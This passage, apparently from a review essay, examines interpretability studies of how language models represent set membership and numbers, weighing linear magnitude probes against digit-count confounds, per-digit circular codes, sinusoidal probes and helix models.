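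Hergert and colleagues stress that inconsistency across orders was much more common than errors. Part of this gap arises because they count a query as inconsistent if even one order of the elements changes the answer, and a positive query has 24 orders. If 1% of answers were wrong at random, about 21% of positive queries would include at least one error. The actual share was a few percent, so the errors cluster on particular combinations of query and template.

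The third influence was the meaning of the words. Models answered "yes" more often for an element that had been removed from the set than for an intruder, which Hergert and colleagues call semantic leakage. They name Llama-3.1-70B as the only exception, but their figures show that Llama-3.3-70B is another. The comparison is also uneven, because they tested removed members with all 22 sets but intruders only with the complete and related sets. Still, leakage is plausible for the complete sets, because the models had already supplied the missing suit, and a tendency to complete the list would push the answer towards "yes".

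With the simplest prose templates, all seven models tended to make fewer errors on related words than on unrelated ones. But in Python code, related numbers such as 100, 200, 300, 400 seemed to cause more errors than unrelated numbers, except in the two largest Llamas. With the simpler Python prompts, models also made more errors on number sets in general than on word sets, though this was not true of every model.

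### A missing concept or a disturbed answer

Hergert and colleagues conclude that language models lack a "crisp and robust set concept". An alternative is that the models determine membership reliably and the format of the prompt sometimes disturbs the step from there to the answer. Suppose that a model says "yes" when a score a is positive, with

a = m + f.

Here m is how much the element's presence or absence in the list contributes to the model's answer, and f is the contribution of everything else, such as a template that favours "no". If other factors disturb only the answer, m is the same for every list order and every kind of element, and the model makes errors when f outweighs m. If the model has no stable concept of a set, m changes with the order of the list and the meaning of the elements.

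If the disturbed-answer account is right, a query that fails in one template should usually succeed in another, and changing the reply format should change which queries fail. If the concept is unstable, the model should have trouble with the same queries in many wordings, and with other questions about the same set, such as whether two lists contain the same elements.

Several results suggest that the models can determine membership but that the wording of the prompt disturbs their answers. Most queries that failed in prose did not fail in Python, and error patterns also differed between prose templates that put the set first and those that put the element first. The perfect templates are hard to explain if the models can't determine membership. With each of these templates, all seven models answered 3,024 queries correctly, for a total of 21,168 correct answers. Even if each answer had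 only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of no errors would be less than one in a billion. Almost all of Mistral's errors also went in one direction, as they would if some templates made "no" more likely.

The order effect is the best evidence on the other side, because the template stays the same while the answer changes. But it is not conclusive, because if a template brings the score close to zero, a slight effect of order on f is enough to change the answer. The dispute is also partly about what "concept" means. One can reasonably require that a concept of a set work in any clear wording, and by that standard the models fail even if m never changes.

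*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether the form of the reply affects how many items models can count before they start making errors. Across seven model configurations, writing the total in words instead of figures changed this limit by a factor of between 0.80 and 1.28, with a median of 1.00. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low, whether in figures, words or spaced digits. For 297 items, it answered "one hundred ninety-seven". The error therefore did not come from writing the final answer, but it could have occurred during the roughly 1,800 tokens of reasoning before the reply. The models in the membership study had to answer in one word, so this result does not carry over to them.

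More prompts of the same kind can't separate m from f, because the answer depends only on whether m + f is positive. If we move some amount from m to f for a particular order of the list, every answer stays the same. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" don't help either, since they too depend only on the sum. A fixed habit can even hide m completely. When Datta and colleagues asked small models how often a letter occurs in a word, the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time, which reveals almost nothing about what they had computed. Datta and colleagues argue from the activations that the correct count was present early on and suppressed later.

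The corresponding test for membership would examine a model's activations, including those of the attention heads that select list items, on prompts the model answers wrongly. If the activations still separate members from non-members, and intervening on that difference changes the answer as predicted, the error comes from a later step. If the difference weakens when the suits swap places, Hergert and colleagues are right about the concept.

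## Probes for digit count and magnitude

A linear probe can recover the logarithm of a number from a language model's activations with an R² close to 1, which researchers have taken as evidence that the model encodes how large the number is. However, activations that encoded only the digit count could produce nearly the same R², because a number's digit count largely determines its logarithm.

### How much of a number's size is its length

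We can write any positive integer as n = m × 10ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the digit count and m, the significand, is at least 1 and less than 10. For 4072, d is 4 and m is 4.072. The logarithm is then a sum:

log₁₀ n = (d − 1) + log₁₀ m.

The first term depends only on the digit count. The second, always less than 1, places the number between two powers of ten.

The base-10 logarithm of a positive whole number is its digit count minus one, plus a fractional part. Suppose a researcher tests numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with every length equally common. Digit count then takes nine equally spaced values, with a variance of (9² − 1)/12 = 6.667. If the numbers are uniform within each length, the variance of the fractional part is only 0.065. Digit count therefore accounts for 6.667/6.732, or 99%, of the variance of the logarithm, so a probe that recovers only digit count can predict the logarithm with an R²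 of 0.990.

Drawing integers uniformly from 1 to 999,999 weakens this link but makes digit count too easy to guess, because 90% of them have six digits.

| Numbers tested | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest length | R² for log n from digit count alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 digits, equally common | 11% | 0.990 |
| 2 to 9 digits, equally common | 12.5% | 0.988 |
| Uniform from 1 to 999,999 | 90% | 0.65 |
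| Four digits only | 100% | 0 |

The last row is the cleanest test of magnitude, because any R² above zero must come from the significand. When the numbers have mixed lengths, researchers can still compute R² separately within each length. In the first design, an overall R² of 0.995 means the probe explains only about half of the variance within lengths, while 0.999 means it explains about 90%.

A probe with a near-perfect R² may have recovered only the digit count and the first digit. A four-digit number that starts with 4 must lie between 4,000 and 4,999, and in the first design these two facts together give an R² of 0.9998. The median relative error is more informative. It would be 58% for a regression that used only the digit count, about 5% with the first digit as well, and about half a percent with the first two digits.

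A linear probe for log n could succeed even if the model never combined digit count and first digit into one quantity. The probe computes a weighted sum, so if the activations held the digit count in some coordinates and the first digit in others, the probe could add the two itself.

Yadav (2026) argues in an informal write-up, *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, that models work roughly this way, mostly counting digits and using the first digit as a correction. The scholarly studies do not go that far, but their results are relevant to the claim.

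### Numbers in addition problems

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used data much like those in the table's first row. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each addend length from 2 to 10 digits, with both addends in a question the same length. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral-7B, all of which split numbers into single-digit tokens. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict log₂ n from the activation at the number's last digit. They used 80% of the questions for training and 10% for testing.

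R² was high at every layer, including the first, and the researchers concluded that the models encode the value of numbers linearly. Here, "linearly" means that a linear probe can predict a number's logarithm. The result is therefore compatible with *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), which found that models space larger numbers more closely together, much like a logarithmic scale.

The high scores are weak evidence that the probes recovered magnitude, because digit count alone would give an R² of 0.990 on this data. Zhu and colleagues also found that fewer than 50% of predictions fell within 1% of the true number at any layer. A probe that recovered the digit count and the first two digits exactly would exceed 80%, so the linear probes were less precise than that. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units showed no clear advantage. The exact number may still be present in another form.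 On three-digit arithmetic, Sun and colleagues had more success with a probe that reads an angle than with a linear regression.

After the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave nearly the same estimate to all numbers of the same length, so the plotted predictions formed horizontal bands. Yadav's description fits this layer well. An untrained baseline might produce the same bands, since the token positions alone indicate the length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values closely, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number roughly from its length and then refines the estimate.

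Their control experiment gives better evidence than the R² scores. For each question they generated a random number c with the same digit count as the addends a and b, and trained probes to predict c from the same activations. They meant this as a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, but c is new in every question, so a probe can't memorise it and can learn only its length from the activations.

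The control therefore measures how well a probe can predict a number from its digit count alone, which is more useful here than measuring the probe's capacity to memorise. A good probe for c should recover the digit count and nothing about the significand, giving an R² of about 0.990 and a mean squared error of about 0.72 on the log₂ scale. Any improvement on this when the probe predicts a or b must come from information about the significand. The probes did predict a and b better than c, so the activations contain more than digit count. Zhu and colleagues present the difference as a heat map of squared errors, without a summary number, so the control doesn't establish how much information about the significand the activations contain.

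In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zhu and colleagues controlled for length by probing eight-digit numbers for the value of the digits read so far, such as 123 at the third digit of 12345678. All targets at a given position have the same number of digits, so digit count explains none of their variance. R² stayed stable as the partial number grew, although the share of predictions within 1% of the target fell considerably. They concluded that the models build up a number's value digit by digit. This is good evidence against a code for length alone, but not against Yadav's combination of length and first digit, because the first digit explains about 98% of the variance of the logarithm among numbers of equal length.

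### Distances between numbers

Another way to separate magnitude from digit count is to compare the activations for different numbers, without training a probe. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, borrowed this approach from psychology. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people notice between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities, as it would if the mind placed them on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs in the upper half of the layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

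In Llama's best layers, differences in log n explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences in n explained 14% to 32%. Zhu and colleagues had probed log₂ n, so they and Cacioli did not disagree on this point, though he describes them as favouring a linear target and presents his result as settling a dispute.

Cacioli then compared log-magnitude with digit count as explanations of the distances. Log-magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation that digit count left unexplained (its partial R²), while digit count accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation that log-magnitude left unexplained. His list separates the two predictors better than the addition data do, because digit count explains about 86% of the variance of log n in his list and 99% in the addition data. Log-magnitude could not have added so much if the distances depended almost entirely on digit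 count.

However, apart from 15 and 150, every number in the list is a single non-zero digit followed by zeros, such as 7, 40 or 300, so its digit count and first digit determine it completely. Cacioli's regression included digit count but not the first digit, so it attributed any effect of the first digit to log-magnitude. The results are evidence against a code based on digit count alone, but they do not rule out one that combines digit count and first digit.

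The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the logarithmic pattern. Llama 3 encodes 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, so the number of tokens can't indicate the digit count. The pattern still appears, which is strong evidence by itself. A separate check on single-token numbers changed R² by only about 0.006, but this adds little because there was almost nothing to exclude. A similar check would be impossible in Mistral, which splits all 26 numbers into several tokens.

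Cacioli's preprint on digit-count boundaries tests whether digit count explains anything beyond magnitude. For the numbers from 4 to 20, Cacioli modelled the distances between activations using differences in log n, then added a variable that was 1 if a pair lay on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the layers he focused on, this variable explained a further 5% of the variation in Llama 3 and 27% in Phi-3.5, with Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 in between. The distance between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between neighbouring numbers. There was no such jump around 15, where he placed an artificial boundary as a control.

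The effect was larger at 100. With numbers from 70 to 130, adding the boundary improved the fit by 4 to 13 times as much as it had at ten. Llama 3 had the greatest relative increase. It encodes both 99 and 100 as single tokens, so a change in token count can't be the cause. The boundary effect also appeared in the models' answers. When Llama 3 judged which of two numbers was larger, its confidence averaged 8.4 for pairs on opposite sides of ten and 7.8 for pairs on the same side with equal differences in log n.

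These results suggest that the activations encode digit count separately from magnitude, but the first digit changes at the same boundaries. Numbers from 70 to 99 begin with 7, 8 or 9, while those from 10 to 19 and from 100 to 130 begin with 1. Numbers on the same side of a boundary may be close together partly because their first digits match. Cacioli's controls can't rule this out, because the numbers he used around 15 and 150 all begin with 1. A boundary at 200 would be a better control, since the first digit changes there and the digit count does not.

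Independent evidence supports taking digit similarity seriously. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers were and found a tension in their judgements between treating digits as a number and treating them as a string. Llama 3 could have learned in training that "100" and "110" are similar as strings, even though each has its own token.

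### The same size in two notations

In ordinary notation, larger numbers need at least as many digits as smaller ones. This isn't true in scientific notation, where 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ have the same number of characters, though the second is a million times the first. A probe that estimated size by counting tokens would fail on such numerals.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of their 11,200 questions asked which of two numbers was larger, one in ordinary notation and one in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The numbers had 2 to 9 digits when written out, with every length equally common. They trained one linear regression on both notations to predict log₂ n from the model's hidden state at each numeral's last token. In Mistral-7B's best layer, the regression's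 R² exceeded 0.998 on held-out questions.

Mixed notation weakens the correlation between magnitude and string length, but the digit count is still easy to find. In scientific notation it is the exponent plus one, so 5.7 × 10² has three digits when written out. A probe that used only the token count for ordinary numerals and the exponent for scientific ones would still have an R² of about 0.988, assuming the numbers were uniform within each length.

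The difference between 0.988 and 0.998 implies that the probe explained more than 80% of the variance among numbers of the same length. The relative error is more informative. Its median was about 2.3%, compared with the 58% expected from digit count alone and the 5% expected from digit count and first digit. The probe therefore recovered more than Yadav's two components, though much less than two full leading digits.

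The evidence that the model has a common scale for the two notations is weaker. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe only on ordinary numerals and tested it on scientific ones, R² fell to 0.56. When they trained on scientific numerals and tested on ordinary ones, it was 0.34. Even a probe that transferred only the digit count should have scored 0.988. A constant offset between the notations could account for some of the loss, because R² penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low, even if they are in the right order. Still, the result suggests that the probe trained on both notations may have combined two separate codes, using some of the thousands of available dimensions for ordinary numerals and others for scientific ones.

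Yuchi and colleagues also trained and tested new probes on decimals and numbers in scientific notation taken from scientific papers. The median error was 19.06%, but R² was only 0.51, so a minority of estimates must have been far off. The 58% baseline doesn't apply because numbers in papers are not spread evenly over lengths. If many are close to 1, for example, a constant guess could have a small median error. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may store numbers with different roles in different parts of the activation, so one linear probe can't recover them all. They also acknowledge that the 2.3% error depended on training and testing with one fixed form of question.

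### Which numbers affect the answer

These results all concern information that a probe can decode. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral-7B uses this information when it adds four-digit numbers, a task on which its answers were mostly correct.

In one experiment they replaced the activation at a single digit with the activation from the same position in another question, where the first addend was 9999. For 5678 + 1234, the model normally answers 6912. After they replaced the activation at the 7, it answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234. Their probes could decode the partial number from these activations, 567 in the original question and 999 in the other. But the model seems to have used only the digit from that position, since using the partial number should have changed the answer far more. The same happened at the other three digits. Replacing activations at words other than the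 numbers had almost no effect, even though probes could decode the numbers there too.

In their other experiment, they pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found for the model's answer, both at the last position of the question and at each new token. They counted a trial as successful if the answer became larger. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 succeeded in 73% of trials, much more often than a baseline that only lengthened the activation. Pushing in the opposite direction to get smaller answers worked in a similar range of layers.

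This shows that the direction affects the answer, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents magnitude separately from length. The probe learned the direction from numbers of 2 to 10 digits, where length accounts for nearly all the variance. Making an answer one digit longer counts as a success, because it also makes the answer larger. In one example, 2936 + 3519, the model's answer changed from 6455 to 12515. Zhu and colleagues also tried to set an exact new value by moving the activation until the probe's reading matched it, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that adding a vector moves the activation outside the region the model normally uses.

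A more selective experiment would fit the direction using only numbers of the same length. If pushing along it moved 2,000 towards 8,000 without adding a digit, the direction would represent something other than digit count. One could then test a direction for length in the same way, by checking whether pushing along it adds a digit without changing the first digit.

In the Weber's-law study, Cacioli likewise pushed activations along a magnitude direction while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama 3, this shifted the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where distances between numbers fitted the logarithmic pattern best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Mistral also showed a much larger shift at the earlier of the two layers tested (0.011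 compared with 0.001). The direction came from numerals, but some of the comparisons used number words, so the early effect is hard to explain by digit-string length alone.

The effect is small, however, and the direction is uncertain because, with only 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, the probe could fit log n perfectly in infinitely many ways. Cacioli points out that the later layers might still use magnitude in a form that a push along one direction does not disturb.

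The layer 5 finding and the addition experiments, where pushing worked best in layers 14 to 19, are both consistent with models using the input numbers in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. In the addition experiments, Zhu and colleagues were pushing the answer, which the model has to compute first. When they replaced activations at the input numbers, the effect was large only before layer 14, and after layer 20 only the last position mattered.

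### Probes and written comparisons

Yuchi and colleagues compared the answers they could decode from the models' activations with the answers the models wrote. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on the activation at the end of each question to predict which number was larger. For the written answers, they gave the model one solved example before each question. The last column of the table gives written accuracy after they trained the model on the same kind of question.

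| Model | Written, one example | Linear classifier | Written, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

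The classifiers can't have relied on digit count if both numbers in a pair had the same length, as the description of the data suggests. But comparing first digits, and guessing at random when they match, would be right 94.4% of the time, because the first digits of equal-length numbers differ in eight cases out of nine. Accuracy is close to that figure for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 and clearly above it for Llama-2 and Qwen3.

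Comparing the regression probes' estimates of the two magnitudes worked less well. Accuracy declined when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two and was at chance when they differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much better on such pairs. Those models may compare the numbers internally, so that by the end of the question the activation contains the result as well as the two sizes.

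Much of the gap between the classifier's scores and the models' written scores came from how the models interpreted the task, so the low written scores do not show that the models lack access to this information. All seven models compared two numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. In the mixed questions, Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the solved example, whatever the values were. More examples, with the correct answer alternating between positions, improved every model and removed this position bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. The classifier was also trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the models' prompt contained only one. After training on the same 8,000 questions, the models averaged 91.6% on their written answers.

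The comparison itself may be part of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 94% with one example, but only 75% to 85% on numbers within about 7% of each other, even with several examples. The smaller models were near chance on those pairs.

To test whether better internal comparisons lead to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the classifier's error to the training objective. Average written accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 became slightly worse. The gain suggests that the internal comparison and the written answer are connected. But the added objective changed the models, so the result doesn't show whether the original models used the information the probes found. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require intervening on the activations during a run.

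A study of measurement units gives reason to doubt that models compare single magnitudes at all. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct answer depends on a sum, much like the one for log n:

log(r₁/r₂) + log(s₁/s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units. If the sum is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it is about −0.04, because the larger number and the smaller unit nearly cancel. The models did well when the sum was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

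Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the correct sum gave an R² of 0.69, while two simple cues, indicating only which number and which unit was larger, gave 0.82. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6, the correct sum explained only 2% of the variance and the simple cues explained 76%. Changing the activations associated with either cue also shifted the answer in the expected direction. The models' preferences therefore fit a combination of separate cues better than an exact conversion to a common scale.

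The digit count of 570 sets its scale, as the exponent does in 5.7 × 10² and the unit does in 5.7 km. A model could represent scale separately from the leading digits and combine the two only when it has to answer. A linear probe for log n would still score almost perfectly, because the probe itself would add the contributions from the scale and the leading digits.

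## Digit-by-digit and periodic codes

The best linear probes for magnitude miss the true number by about 2%, or about 3 on a sum of 130. Yet *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact answer to 98% of additions of two numbers below 100. The model presumably holds exact numbers in some other form. Researchers have proposed a separate code for each decimal digit, or a set of positions on circles.

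### A number as a set of angles

A circle with period T works like a clock face with T equally spaced marks. The number n sits at the point

circle_T(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position. With T = 10, the number 47 is seven tenths of the way round, at 252°, with coordinates (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 7 and 1,237 are at the same point. With T = 100, 47 is at 169.2°, or (−0.98, 0.19), between 46 and 48.

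The circle with period 100 alone identifies any number from 0 to 99, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise turns 47 into 48. The marks on the circle with period 10 are 36° apart. The two circles together tolerate much more noise, because one gives the rough position and the other gives the last digit.

A per-digit code instead gives each decimal digit its own circle with ten marks. For 47, the units digit 7 is at 252° and the tens digit 4 is at 144°. All numbers from 40 to 49 share this tens position, and 50 is at the next mark. Levy and Geva suggest that such a code protects against noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but on a digit's circle it is too small to turn one digit into another.

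### Errors that follow the digits

Levy and Geva found that when the correct sum is 833, models are more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834, the errors expected if a model stored the sum as a slightly imprecise quantity. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight addends, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one.

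A wrong digit could also come from an error in the addition itself, such as a lost carry. Their second test avoids this problem because the model only had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. Closeness in value made almost no difference to accuracy. Llama 3 was right on 94% of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit, even though 121 and 122 are much harder to tell apart on a number line than 121 and 821.

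### Probing one digit at a time

To look for digits in the activations, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit position. The probe is a matrix P with two rows, chosen to minimise the sum of

‖Px − circle_b(t)‖²

over the training numbers, where x is the activation, b the base and t the digit. The angle of Px, as a fraction of a full turn, times b gives the predicted digit. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In other bases accuracy was mostly below 20%, although base 5 did better than the rest.

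A probe using a single circle with 2,000 marks gave the right number less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence against a code for the whole value because the marks are only 0.18° apart. Bases close to 10 are a fairer comparison. Bases 9 and 11 need four digits for numbers up to 2,000, as base 10 does, and their marks are about as far apart. Base 13 needs only three digits. The probes did much worse in all three than in base 10, so task difficulty does not explain base 10's advantage. Levy and Geva also report evidence that the base-10 probes work on numbers written as words.

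The results do not show that each digit has its own circle. Suppose the model has only a smooth circle with period 100. The tens probe can rotate this circle back by 16.2° to cancel the average effect of the units digit. Its output is then 3.55 for 40, 4.25 for 47 and 4.45 for 49, all of which round to 4. The probe would decode every tens digit correctly if there were no noise. Noise would cause errors mostly on numbers that end in 0 or 9, so breaking down the probe's errors by last digit could distinguish the two codes.

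Levy and Geva then intervened on the activations of Llama 3 8B as it processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the predicted number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half of the cases, the answer was within roughly one step of the changed digit. A random answer would come that close up to 20% of the time for the hundreds digit but only 0.3% of the time for the units digit, so the units result is the most impressive.

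Moving the activation along a linear magnitude direction produced the target less than 1% of the time, so the model seems to use the circular directions. Levy and Geva acknowledge that it may have other codes, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3. The intervention does not show whether the circles are separate, because half a turn on a smooth circle with period 100 would also change 375 to 325.

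### Sinusoidal probes

A probe can also look for many periods at once. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the learned token vectors for 0 to 999 in models with one token for each of these numbers. Their probe computes

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x).

The matrix W_in compresses the token vector x to 100 numbers. S lists the sines and cosines of every integer from 0 to 999 at fixed frequencies, and W_out maps these into the same 100 dimensions. The probe predicts the integer whose vector best matches the compressed x. Because S has an entry for every integer in this range, the probe can identify a number that was not in its training data.

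Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe on a twentieth of the numbers at a time, held out from training, and let it choose among all thousand. Accuracy was nearly perfect for most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and higher than with linear, logarithmic or binary versions of the probe. Accuracy fell to zero when they used random vectors or shuffled the real vectors among the numbers, so the probe relied on information in the real vectors.

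OLMo 2 32B was the exception, since its token vectors had little of the wave-like pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 2.58% and 1.42% for Llama 3 1B. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require sinusoidal token vectors, although OLMo 2 32B may form a periodic code in later layers.

Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether models make mistakes on the numbers that the probe misreads. The share of errors involving such a number ranged from 0% to 41%, but these shares mean little unless we know how often the numbers occur in the tests. For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999, and misreading was linked to errors in addition but not in subtraction. Only 4 could appear in the addition test, which used numbers from 1 to 499, and it occurs in 0.4% of the pairs but in up to 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, the misread numbers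 occur in 0.6% of the pairs and 0.4% of the errors.

An intervention by Kadlčík and colleagues gave some further support. They adjusted the four vectors until the probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate with these numbers then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplication.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the probes to activations in ordinary sentences on subjects such as cooking and medicine. Sinusoidal probes recovered more than 80% of held-out numbers in almost all cases. A probe trained at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked at the others, except the first and last. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text. A code identified only from prompts such as "375 + 0 =" may therefore differ from the one used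 in other contexts.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined a line and several circles in one formula. They modelled the activation for a number a as C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a increases, the point goes round the circles while advancing along the line, which makes the shape a generalised helix. B has nine entries, though the sine with period 2 is always zero.

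They ran their most detailed tests on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model an addition whose first number was not a, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix point for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer for a. For comparison, they inserted the actual activation for a, its first nine principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives the largest increase at any layer.

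| Task | Actual activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect of the actual activation. Removing just the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. On division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, the helix did worse than the principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the activations may contain structure that the helix misses.

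Finding the remainder after division by 2 is the closest of these tasks to set membership, because it separates odd from even numbers. But its results are poor evidence for the circle with period 2, because most of the effect on this task probably had another source. A polynomial of degree nine can't track evenness, since it can change sign at most nine times between 0 and 99, yet it still produced an increase of 0.88.

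When Kantamneni and Tegmark plotted the first principal component of GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 360, they found a sharp break at 100 and inferred that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Token count can't explain the break, because each of these numbers is a single token. The change of first digit can't explain it either if there is no similar break at 200 or 300. They fitted their helix only to numbers below 100, which avoids the break.

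### Which remainders a linear probe can find

Researchers often detect periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which treats the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on as a signal and measures its strength at each period. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined. The peaks appear even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, though a linear probe can't recover remainders from that list.

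A simple example in the paper's proof explains how this can happen. Place each number on a line at

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten separate groups, one for each last digit, and a linear probe can read the digit perfectly. With A unchanged and B = 50, e(n) is 5n, an ordinary number line. The last digit cycles through its ten values a hundred times along this line, but a linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Total power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

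The paper also claims that no linear probe can beat chance without such power, which is too strong. Zero power means that the averages for all remainders are equal, which rules out only a perfect probe. If three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

The trained networks are a better demonstration than the proof, because an ordinary number line has no peak that stands out from neighbouring periods. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet probes for the last digit performed at chance on the LSTM and reached a kappa of 85% on the transformer. In the LSTM, differences among numbers with the same last digit obscured the differences between last digits. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's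 input forward unchanged, raised the LSTM's kappa to 39%.

The separable code also depends on the contexts in which numbers appear in the training text. When the researchers replaced each number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the transformer's peaks remained but probe accuracy fell to chance.

In pretrained models, the results vary with the divisor T. The table shows kappa, in percent, for probes tested on held-out numbers.

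| Model | T = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The remainder depends on only the last digit when dividing by 2, 5 or 10, on the last two digits for 4, and on every digit for 3, 7 and 9. Llama 3 8B is still almost perfect for 3. The helix does not explain this, because none of its circles has a period divisible by 3. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, does well on every divisor.

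*Convergent Evolution* presents numbers up to 999,999 as a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. That token still contains the last digit, which is enough to find the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. In Llama 3, the last token of a six-digit number also gives the remainder after division by 1,000. Finding the remainder after division by 7 does require the earlier token, and every model tested was at or near chance on that task.

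### Shapes inherited from other concepts

Even when the activations for a concept form a clear shape, the shape may come from a related concept. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested this for addition and multiplication with numbers below 100, using GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They examined 108 concepts, such as carries and digits of the answer, at the equals sign that ends the prompt. They treated each combination of model, layer, concept and preprocessing as a separate case.

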